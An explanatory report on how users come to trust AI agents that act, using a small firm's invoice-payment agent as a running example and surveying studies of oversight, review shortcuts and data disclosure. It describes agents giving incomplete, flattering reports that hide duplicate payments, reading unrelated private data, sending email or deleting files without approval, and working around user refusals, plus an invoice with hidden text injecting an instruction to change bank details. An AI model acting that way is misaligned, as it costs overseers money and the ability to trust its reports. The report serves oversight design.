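# What information users need to trust AI systems that take actions in real work

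## What does it mean to trust an AI system that acts?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal by using software tools. It contains the same sort of language model as a chatbot, but the software around the model lets its output open a file, send an email, change a database record or move money. People now delegate office work, purchases and programming to agents, and must decide how much to let an agent do and how closely to check it. Researchers studied that problem long before language models existed, mostly with pilots and the operators of industrial plants, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

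### One run, from instruction to report

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, and it repeats this until it finishes the task or needs a person. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells agents built on them.

A small firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can read the mailbox, read and edit the accounting system, and send payments from the firm's bank account. This month 40 invoices have arrived, and 34 are ordinary. One comes from a supplier whose bank details have changed. Two are duplicates of invoices the firm has already paid, and three match no purchase order, the firm's record that somebody ordered the goods.

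The run starts when the bookkeeper tells the model to pay this month's supplier invoices. The instruction joins the rest of the model's context, which is all the information the model has when it decides what to do. Here the context also includes the firm's standing rules, descriptions of the available tools and some notes stored from last month. The model then writes a plan to collect the invoices, match each one to a purchase order, enter it in the accounts and pay it. Its first action is to search the mailbox. The model cannot do this by itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format and ordinary software runs the search. The result, a list of 40 messages, is added to the context and shapes the next action. The agent opens an invoice, looks up the purchase order, compares the amounts, records the invoice and sends the payment, then starts on the next invoice. At five actions per invoice,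 the run takes about 200 actions.

The plan doesn't cover the invoice with the new bank details. The agent could stop and ask the bookkeeper. It could also search the mailbox, find an email announcing the supplier's new account, update the record and pay. The email may be genuine, but a fraudster would send the same one, and the bookkeeper's instruction doesn't make clear whether the agent should act on it.

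Suppose the agent pays the invoices and then reports that it paid 37 and held 3 because they matched no purchase order. The report is true, but it leaves out that the agent paid two bills twice and sent money to an account that nobody had verified. A bookkeeper who reads only the report can't know about either problem.

A better model might have stopped, but the model is only one of four components that Anthropic distinguishes. The others are the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), the tools, and the environment, which determines what files and systems the agent can reach. One line in the harness, "never pay a changed account without confirmation", could make the same model stop. So the bookkeeper has to judge all four components together, and a model's general reputation covers only part of that.

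### What changes when a system acts

A wrong answer from a chatbot does no harm until somebody uses it, but an agent can act on its own mistake before anyone intervenes. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes tools as both sensors, through which an agent perceives the world, and effectors, through which it changes the world. In the paper's examples of what can go wrong, a shopping agent spends money in unintended ways or leaks a credit card number, and a coding agent overwrites the family photos.

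Some of these effects are irreversible. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers the best available figure for how common irreversible actions are. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests to a tool) by its customers' agents, about 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but Claude classified the calls, looking at each in isolation, and nearly half were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The average is also a poor guide to any particular job. In the invoice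 run, 37 of roughly 200 actions are payments, or more than 18%, and a payment to a fraudster's account is hard to recover.

Errors can also spread before anyone checks the work. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that a coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, far too fast for a person to intervene. Slower errors can spread too, because later steps use earlier results. Once the agent has saved the wrong account number in the accounting system, next month's payment will go to the same wrong account, and this time the invoice and the record will match.

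The user also has to judge how the agent gets its results. Suppose the agent reads through the owner's correspondence about salaries while looking for the three missing purchase orders. It doesn't find them, so it holds the invoices and reports them correctly. The bookkeeper gets the desired outcome, but the agent has opened data the task did not call for, and checking the payments would not reveal that. Bansal and colleagues similarly note that an agent's fix for a software bug may work and still open a security hole or remove an unrelated function.

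### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, gives the most useful definition of trust for this purpose. It defines trust as the attitude of a person who expects an agent, either a human or a machine, to further the person's goals, although the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The question of trust does not arise if nothing can go wrong or the outcome does not matter to the person.

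Reliance is behaviour, such as delegating the invoices, approving a payment or accepting the final report. Other authors had defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the act itself. Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent behaviour from matching attitude. A bookkeeper who seriously doubts the agent may still approve all 40 payments late on a Friday because the suppliers are waiting. Another may trust the agent completely but pay by hand because there are only two invoices that week and setting up the run would take longer. In each case, a questionnaire would show the bookkeeper's attitude, a usage log would show the behaviour, and the two would not match.

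Trustworthiness belongs to the agent and its set-up. If the agent never compares account numbers, no amount of confidence on the bookkeeper's part will make it safe with changed bank details. Lee and See's diagram of trust treats trustworthiness as the automation's capability, which is a little narrow for a system with access to a mailbox, since a very capable agent can still read things it has no business reading. Their account of what trust rests on is broader. It has three bases:

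- performance, or what the automation does and has done (how many of last month's invoices it handled correctly);
- process, or how it operates (whether it compares each account number with the stored one);
- purpose, or why its designers built it (matching invoices, say, and not detecting fraud).

They argue that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A bookkeeper who knows only that last month went well can't tell whether the agent checked the account numbers or whether none had changed.

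### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds that level, and distrust when it falls below it. They add two refinements that matter for agents, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. If one agent is right half the time and another nearly always, and the bookkeeper trusts them about equally, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Suppose the firm's agent handles 99 of 100 ordinary invoices correctly but only 6 of 10 with changed bank details. A single level of trust for all invoices will be too low for the ordinary ones and much too high for those with changed bank details. The right level may also change over time, for example if the developer replaces the underlying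 model.

Some evidence suggests that being suspicious of automation doesn't make people better at catching its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. This is one surprising result under one condition, but it fits research on trust between people, where high trusters are no more gullible than others and may be better judges of who deserves trust.

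People whose trust is poorly calibrated may rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call misuse, or neglect or underuse it, which they call disuse. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. In the invoice case, misuse is accepting "37 paid" without checking the changed account, and disuse is re-keying all 34 ordinary invoices by hand because the agent once got one wrong.

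False alarms are a common reason for disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often cause them by ignoring how rare the real problem is. When the problem is rare, even a decent alarm can give mostly false warnings. Suppose the agent flags every changed bank account but also wrongly flags one in ten of the other invoices. If 40 invoices include one real case, the bookkeeper gets about five warnings, four of them false, and after a few months may stop reading them. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for automating a function without regard for how this affects the people left working with it. The bookkeeper then gets blamed for a fault that lies with whoever set up the job.

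A related term is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information, even when the contrary information is correct. It can lead to errors of commission, such as approving the new account because the agent recommends it, even though the supplier's old details are on the screen. It can also lead to errors of omission, such as not looking for the duplicates because the agent raised no warning about them. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes how people anchor on an AI system's recommendation and then gather information around it, which makes their check less independent than it seems.

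### What the information is for

If users' trust is to match a system's performance, the information they get must support situation awareness, a concept Endsley described in older work on pilots. Keeping the information in a log is not enough. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) quotes a definition of situation awareness with three levels: noticing the elements of a situation, understanding their meaning, and anticipating their status in the near future.

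For the changed bank details, noticing means seeing that the account number on the invoice differs from the stored one. Understanding means knowing that the only evidence for the change is an email, and that fraudsters send such emails. Anticipating means recognising that the payment will go out today and that later payments will go to the same account. A complete list of 200 actions might help a patient reader notice the change without helping them understand it or anticipate what follows. A single sentence at the right moment ("new account, announced by email only, payment goes at four o'clock") could help with all three. Only experiments can show whether more information brings people's trust closer to an agent's performance.

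People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's self-rated awareness and objective measures of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported growing more complacent. So a bookkeeper's sense that they know the state of the invoices is weak evidence that they do.

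### The monitoring that automation leaves behind

When an agent does the bookkeeping, the bookkeeper has to monitor it, which may be harder than doing the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about process plants and flight decks, explains why. Designers automate what they can and leave people with whatever remains, which is mostly monitoring, plus taking over when something goes wrong.

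People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Taking over is also hard, because skills and knowledge fade without practice. A bookkeeper who has not matched an invoice for a year may no longer remember which supplier tends to bill twice. People also lose their sense of what is going on. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called in by an alarm has to act on minimal information.

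The most serious irony is that a firm automates a decision because the computer makes it faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to confirm that the computer decided correctly. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The person can judge only whether the decision looks acceptable. To trace how the computer reached it, the person needs the computer to use methods and a pace that people can follow, even if these are not the most efficient. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because automation can compensate for a fault and hide it until it is beyond control. The agent's tidy report of 37 payments is an example of such a hidden failure.

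The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they must. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. For example, after ten months of invoice runs without errors, an overseer is less likely to catch an error in the eleventh.

How much of this applies to office agents is debatable. Bainbridge's operators watched a continuous process that could not be put on hold, whereas payments can be held overnight, and nobody needs to watch the agent while it works. Checking is also sometimes easier than doing the work. Confirming the new bank details takes one phone call to a number the firm already had, and it doesn't require following the model's computations. This suggests giving the bookkeeper a few well-chosen items to check instead of a long run to watch, which only works if the right items reach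 the bookkeeper before the money leaves.

Five kinds of information help users identify those items. Context used is the information the model had when it decided, such as the supplier's email or an outdated rule about approvals. Data accessed is everything the agent opened along the way, including the salary correspondence, which doesn't show in the result. Actions taken are the agent's searches, edits and payments, in order. Failures include the duplicates it missed as well as any step that returned an error. Handoffs are the points where the agent stops and passes a decision to a person, as it should have done with the changed account.

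## What do people who work with agents say they need to see?

An early answer came from people who build agents. In late 2024 Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, listed twelve problems in communication between agents and users. Five concern what a user needs to learn from the agent:

- what it can do;
- what it is about to do;
- what it is doing now;
- whether it has caused side effects;
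- whether it has achieved the goal.

Three more concern what the user has to tell the agent: the goal, any preferences about how to reach it, and what to do differently next time. The other four are general and cover how users can verify an agent's behaviour, how to keep it consistent, how much detail to give, and which past interactions the agent should consider.

The list is a set of informed guesses based on the literature and the researchers' own experience of building agents. They did not survey users. Their examples show why the items are harder to provide than they seem. When they asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset about leaves, it charted simulated data because its code tool had no internet access, even though the product could browse the web. A user who knew only that it could browse would have expected the real data. In a hypothetical example, an agent that manages social media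 accounts sends its owner so many updates that the owner misses the important one, about a post that now coincides with a sensitive industry event.

The list has no separate item for what the agent has read, though the examples mention it, or for what happens when a user tries to step in. A later taxonomy, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), covers the second gap. It includes a separate failure for cases where someone notices a problem and tries to stop the agent or take over, but does not regain control.

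### What developers check and what they doubt

The most detailed evidence on what users want comes from programmers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. All of them used agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

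People who work with agents mostly come to understand an agent by inspecting what it has done. In the survey, 73.9% said they review the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% check its reasoning trace or logs, and 39.1% use another tool or agent to check the work. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent reports a change without showing it.

People who work with agents may overestimate how well they understand them. In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had half an hour or more to discuss it, described partial understanding or none. And 62.6% of survey respondents doubted whether agents were taking the actions they reported taking. These answers are consistent only if "understanding" means understanding what is visible. One interviewee said they could follow the output but not what went on "under the hood".

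Another interviewee trusted their tool, "but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". They worried particularly about which files the agent had opened, which they found hard to follow from its reasoning trace. Someone can hold both views if trust means expecting the agent to serve their goals. A bookkeeper, for example, can expect the invoices to come out right and still not believe the line "I checked every account number" without seeing the comparison. Others trusted an agent because of its surroundings, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage) or their employer's safeguards. That trust can be well placed even if nobody believes the agent's reports. But doubting an agent's claims does not reliably lead people to check them. The interviewee who doubted their tool's claims also described a three-hour deadline under which they read nothing, tested the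 result and shipped it.

### What they refuse and what they ask for

Of the 107 respondents, 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never give it root access, which means control of the whole machine. While 69.2% were less likely to allow deletion, only 23.4% ruled it out. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more comfortable with read-only access, which seems inconsistent with the first two figures, since an agent only has to read private data to expose it. Presumably most had source code in mind. An agent that pays invoices needs access to email, so an office that refused this access, as most of these programmers would, could not use one.

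People who work with agents vary in how carefully they read approval requests. In a survey that allowed several answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges (76.6%) and at requests they did not expect (63.6%). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the real share is higher. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the task.

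Among survey respondents, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources, 47.7% wanted more transparency about the agent's activity, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed. One interviewee wanted a log of every command. Another imagined a map of the computer's folders that traced the agent's route and marked what it had seen. A third wanted one permanent place to look up which permissions were active and how the agent was using files. One survey respondent wanted to confine the agent to chosen folders and tools so that they would not have to pay attention all the time. More generally, it seems to me that limits enforced by software can replace information that somebody would otherwise have to watch.

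An agent can stray from its task even when its access is limited. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests during a debugging session. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Both users needed to see how the agent's actions compared with what they had asked it to do, which a list of permissions does not show.

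### Oversight before, during and after a run

A log mainly helps users check work afterwards, but oversight starts much earlier. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) distinguishes four forms of oversight, based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, nearly all of whom used coding agents several times a week.

Developers exercise prior control before they hand over a task. This includes deciding how much the agent may do alone, listing things it must never delete, and maintaining a file of standing instructions about the project. Some developers spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. They often had to make these choices without knowing much about how the agent worked or what happened to customer data once it reached another company's model.

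In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out the approach together. The developer asks for a plan, questions it, corrects it, and splits the job into pieces small enough to test separately. Sometimes the developer writes the crucial lines of code to show what they mean. One developer had learned from experience not to skip this stage, because the agent would make a technical decision in one part of a project, lose track of it hours later, and decide differently elsewhere.

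The developers rarely monitored the agent in real time to step in if it went wrong, and most never actively followed its reasoning. The researchers hypothesize that co-planning had already divided the work into small tasks, so the agent finished quickly and the developer could simply wait for the result. Watching the agent also helped little. One developer found its explanations just as confident when they were wrong, and another said that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Developers instead relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

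Given what Bainbridge reported about attention to uneventful processes, it may be sensible not to watch agents work, but only while tasks stay short. About a year later, 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. It is hard to tell whether habits had changed, because people can occasionally interrupt an agent without watching it closely.

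The developers talked most about later review, in which they compare versions of files, run tests and ask the agent for fixes. How thoroughly they reviewed depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer's understanding of the code. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review is laborious because people read someone else's code more slowly than their own, and because each fix may change something elsewhere, so they have to read everything again.

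### Four shortcuts in review

Developers take shortcuts to get through this work, which Dhanorkar and colleagues regard as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The interviews don't measure how often a shortcut lets an error through, but it is fairly easy to see how each one could.

Some developers review the agent's plan instead of its work, and if the plan looks right, they assume the agent followed it. This fails when the agent departs from the plan or when the plan omits the case that matters. For example, a plan to match, enter and pay each invoice would pass this review even though it doesn't mention changed bank details.

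Many people who work with coding agents treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One developer argued that if the tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to read the code. But tests are unlikely to capture everything. They catch only the faults they cover, and when one agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. The researchers cite work on software fixes that pass their tests and still don't function.

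Developers also skim outputs, summaries and explanations for anything odd. Skimming can catch a function with no apparent purpose, but it can miss a wrong account number, which looks much like a right one. Checking is weaker still when it relies on the agent's own account of its work. One developer compared the agent's actions with its explanation, and another asked it to draw a diagram of the changes. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its explanation or diagram may repeat the mistake.

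The last shortcut is to defer to the agent on unfamiliar work. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Deferring is riskiest here because the reviewer is least likely to spot an error. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was reassured when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the agents are right, but it is weak evidence if both models tend to make the same mistake.

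Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and most participants had generous computing budgets. People with longer tasks or less money may oversee agents differently.

### Wrong output or exceeded authority?

Trust in the same agent also varies with the task. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The tasks differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each one, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the researchers' classification of each task and three of the average ratings.

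| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wants agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
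| Check an assignment before submission | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email task stands out, which the researchers attribute to an action that nobody could undo and that another person would see. They argue that high stakes alone can't explain the result, because the submission check had the highest stakes and scored like the easy tasks. But in the submission check the agent only named a file, and the student could verify the choice before acting on it. The comparison is therefore between an action and a piece of advice, and the researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways at once.

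They use the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an agent that did the job competently but took an action the user would not have authorised. The students' comments support the idea. All 20 mentioned that the agent sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email but still thought a person should review it first, in case they wanted to add or remove something. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them. This may be the clearer example, since the schedule was useful and the file did no harm.

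The ratings are less decisive. The email task also had the lowest success score, so weaker output may account for some of the lost trust. The researchers inferred regret from comments, and they had asked students for the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites complaints. Every student also did the tasks in the same order. It is somewhat unclear what "exceeded authority" means here, because the agent had permission to draft and send an email, but nobody had approved the text. On balance, the missing approval explains the complaints better than bad output does, though it is unclear how much of the fall in trust it explains. The students' requests are consistent with this, since 15 of the 20 wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts.

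### Other kinds of work

Almost everyone in these studies writes software or is learning to. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider group. It used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own use of OpenClaw. The posts linked users' values, such as dependability and affordability, disproportionately to the conditions around a run: what it cost, what the agent could access, what it recorded, when it had to ask, and how to install it. The user's value was met in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did the task, 34.7% of posts about the burden on resources, and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk.

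People who pay for their own agents evidently want to know what a run will cost. This is surprising because the list by Bansal and colleagues has no separate item for cost, and it hardly mattered to the well-funded developers at Microsoft. The percentages are shares of posts and don't represent experience in general, since people probably write about risk mostly when something has alarmed them.

Some workers need information that they can pass on. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management, most of whom used older decision systems rather than agents built on language models. A radiologist wanted a warning when a scan's quality might limit the system's performance. Bank staff had to explain a system's loan refusals, so they wanted to know which factors led to a refusal and what the customer could change. Crew members at a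 chain where an automated system assigned stations cared about patterns over time, such as why one colleague always got the same station. Like the bank staff, the bookkeeper would have to explain a system's decision when a supplier rings to ask why the agent has held its invoice.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that lawyers' professional duties require evidence about a particular tool on a particular task, and that general evidence about AI tools is not enough. Under those duties, lawyers must also verify or review the output before relying on it. The paper does not report what lawyers themselves ask for.

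Office workers expect similar things of one another. Interviewees in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) expected colleagues who share AI-supported work to report which sources they used, what they verified and how thoroughly, and what remains unresolved. The same rule would suit an agent's final report. Under that rule, the invoice agent would have had to say that nobody had verified the new bank account.

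There is less evidence on this question from clinical and customer service work. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people involved in healthcare AI and found that agents in that field work under near-total human oversight. However, most of the interviewees were researchers, developers or executives, and few were practising clinicians. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba with 647 customer service workers, some of whom supervised an agent, but it examines service performance rather than what the supervisors needed to see.

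### When wants and needs differ

What people ask for, or feel comfortable with, may not help them catch mistakes. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who tried an AI system for literature reviews reported high trust in its summaries without further checking, even though the system had mandatory checkpoints. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted an agentic system more than a non-agentic one, but relied on it too much in 23.9% of the cases where it was wrong. A system can therefore gain more trust without solving overreliance, though this figure doesn't show that the agentic design made overreliance worse.

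The programmers' answers raise the same doubt. More than half want audit logs, but 42.1% sometimes skip the reasoning traces they already have or stop reading them early, because they are short of time, tired or overloaded with information. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make important actions, unexpected behaviour and accessed resources easier to find, instead of just showing more. A log that nobody routinely reads can still be valuable after something goes wrong, but it is unlikely to prevent a mistake such as a payment to the wrong account.

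## What should an agent show about the information it used and the data it opened?

A bookkeeper who asks what data the agent used for this month's invoices could mean five different things. An interface that answers with a single list of "sources" blurs them:

- **Data within reach** is everything the agent could have opened: the whole mailbox, the accounting system and the bank account.
- **Data opened** is what the agent or its tools read during the run: the 40 invoices, the supplier records and the owner's salary correspondence.
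- **Data in context** is the text that reached the model, such as the invoices, the search results and last month's notes.
- **Data that influenced the result** is whatever made a difference. The email about the supplier's new account changed where the money went, while the salary correspondence changed nothing.
- **Data that left the firm's systems** includes the payment instructions sent to the bank. If the firm rents its model from an outside developer, everything in the context also went to that developer's servers.

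Data can be in one of these groups without being in the one before it. For example, the harness inserts last month's notes into the context at the start, so they are there even if the agent opened nothing. A tool may search 900 supplier records and return one line, so only that line enters the context.

*AgentPrivArena* (2026), a test of how agents handle private data, measured two of these groups separately. Without safeguards, 79.2% of the private items it tracked entered the agent's context, and the agent disclosed at least one item in 46.8% of tasks. The two figures cannot be compared directly because the first counts items and the second counts tasks. But a firm that checked only outgoing messages would miss much of what its agent had read. A model may read less because it explores poorly, and reading less does not always make it safer. Gemini-Flash-2.5 took in the smallest share of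 the items, 62.4%, but other models leaked less.

An agent can also disclose data in places where users don't look, such as a search query. *SPILLage* (2026) tested three commercial web agents on ten shopping requests full of personal details. Brave AI Browsing and ChatGPT Atlas searched for things like "glucose test strips bulk" and left out irrelevant details, such as a divorce. Perplexity Comet sent personal details to websites, including Amazon. Ten requests are too few to rank the products, but a shopper who saw only the finished basket could not have known which agents had shared irrelevant details.

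### How context goes wrong unnoticed

An agent can follow its instructions and still go wrong because information in its context is wrong or missing. For example, it may find a document saying that payments under €5,000 need no second approval, when the firm has since lowered the limit to €1,000. The file's name alone would look reassuring, so the firm's bookkeeper also needs its date and preferably a warning that a newer version exists.

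A stored memory can cause the same problem even if it was accurate when the agent saved it. Last month the bookkeeper allowed one supplier's invoice through without a purchase order, and the agent turned that exception into a rule by noting that this supplier doesn't need one. To catch this, the bookkeeper would have to see the note, when and why the agent saved it, and whether it was in the context for this run. They also need to be able to correct or delete it.

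A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so the software may drop or summarise the earlier part of a long conversation. If the bookkeeper began by writing "hold anything from Harlow until I've rung them", that instruction may be gone from the model's context by the 150th action. The bookkeeper can still see it on screen and so has little reason to suspect the loss. A marker in the conversation could show where the software cut it, along with any summary that replaced the missing part.

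Somebody may also plant an instruction in a document, which is known as prompt injection. For example, an invoice could contain tiny white text telling the agent to change the supplier's bank details before paying. Wu, Yang and colleagues explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) that such a file can steer the model or exploit its wide access to read private data. Developers often give an agent access to far more than a task needs, because it can use only the tools and data it knows about. A link from the change of bank details to the exact words that prompted it would expose the trick, provided the bookkeeper sees it before the payment goes out. Salerno and colleagues describe a defence by Kravchenko and others, in which a separate, disposable branch of the agent reads the untrusted document and returns only checked, structured results. The agent has opened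 the document, but the document's raw text never enters the main context.

In the last case, the agent fills a gap with an assumption. If an invoice gives an amount without a currency, the agent may assume euros. A list of the files it opened would not reveal this, because none of them gave the currency. The agent could state the assumption ("no currency given, paid in euros"), but only if the model detects that it has made one. Ordinary software can handle predictable gaps more dependably, for example by refusing to pay an invoice when the currency field is empty.

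### What each kind of disclosure can establish

The common ways of showing users this information each cover only part of it.

| Disclosure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connector permissions (settings for each linked account) | What the agent could reach | Whether it opened any of it |
| List of files and records read | What the agent opened | How much of each file reached the model, and whether it mattered |
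| Visible, editable memory | Which stored notes could enter the context | Which notes did so in this run, unless the software marks them |
| Source links | That a source was available, if the link is genuine | Whether the source determined the answer |
| Stated assumptions | Which gaps the model reports having filled | Assumptions it did not register, and the effect of those it did |

None of these covers data that left the firm. To track that data, the firm needs software that records what the agent sends out, including search queries and requests to the model's developer.

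A list of files is much better evidence if the software compiles it than if the model writes it from its context. Even so, the bookkeeper learns very little from a file name such as "scan_0412.pdf". Software that interprets the files' contents can be more informative, but the auditing software in *AgentPrivArena* captured only 70.5% of the private items that the agent had read. Delegating work to subagents creates another gap in what users can see. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees could not tell what the subagents were doing or which instructions they were using.

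Commercial products have put more work into linking to sources than into showing what data they accessed. Ouyang and Narechania examined nine chat products in July 2025 for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026). All nine placed references within the text, eight gave clickable addresses, and seven showed something when the user hovered over a reference. By contrast, Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that the agents' permission systems offered limited transparency and control, according to a summary by Salerno and colleagues.

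### Why a citation does not prove influence

Influence is the hardest of the five to establish. Software can record what a model received, but not which parts affected its output. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model actually used the source. A model can produce an answer without using the documents and then find one that supports it, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

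Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this on a small open model. They gave it a question and five passages and required one citation per sentence. Then they copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages.

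The citation moved in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to search for correct answers did no better. These figures measure how easily a few matching words can redirect a citation, which isn't quite the same as the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful. Larger models may do better, but a link still seems to be weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

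A better test of whether a source influenced the agent is to remove it and run the task again. Someone could use a copy of the firm's data with payments switched off, delete the email about the new account, and see whether the agent goes back to the old account. They would have to repeat this several times, because a model's behaviour varies between runs. That is too much work for a routine check, and usually unnecessary, because the bookkeeper needs to know whether the evidence supports the payment, regardless of what the model relied on. Knowing what influenced the agent matters more after a mistake, when the firm wants to fix the cause.

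### Do source displays improve checking?

Sources can help people catch wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI responses. Clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, while explanations made them rely more on both.

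The experiment closest to the invoice case is Irons, Cooper and colleagues' *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). In it, 162 people checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as the location of a study. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. Each person could consult one of three sources: the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or another AI system's explanation of why the detail was or wasn't correct.

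| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people missed many more errors when they had an explanation. Of all the answers, 70% were correct. The averages imply that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers when they had an explanation, about 26% when they had the full article, and about 19% when they had the paragraphs. Explanations also raised people's trust in the system that had extracted the details. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people judged more accurately with the full text than with an explanation.

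The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so professional bookkeepers might be harder to persuade. Still, the result suggests that an agent should show the account number on the invoice next to the stored one, link to the supplier's email, and leave out any paragraph explaining why the payment is fine.

This only helps people who look, and many don't. When Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from the nine chat products, hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every product. The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Sources that nobody opens can even do harm, since Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that citations increased trust even when they were random. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, though people with doubts may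 be more likely to check.

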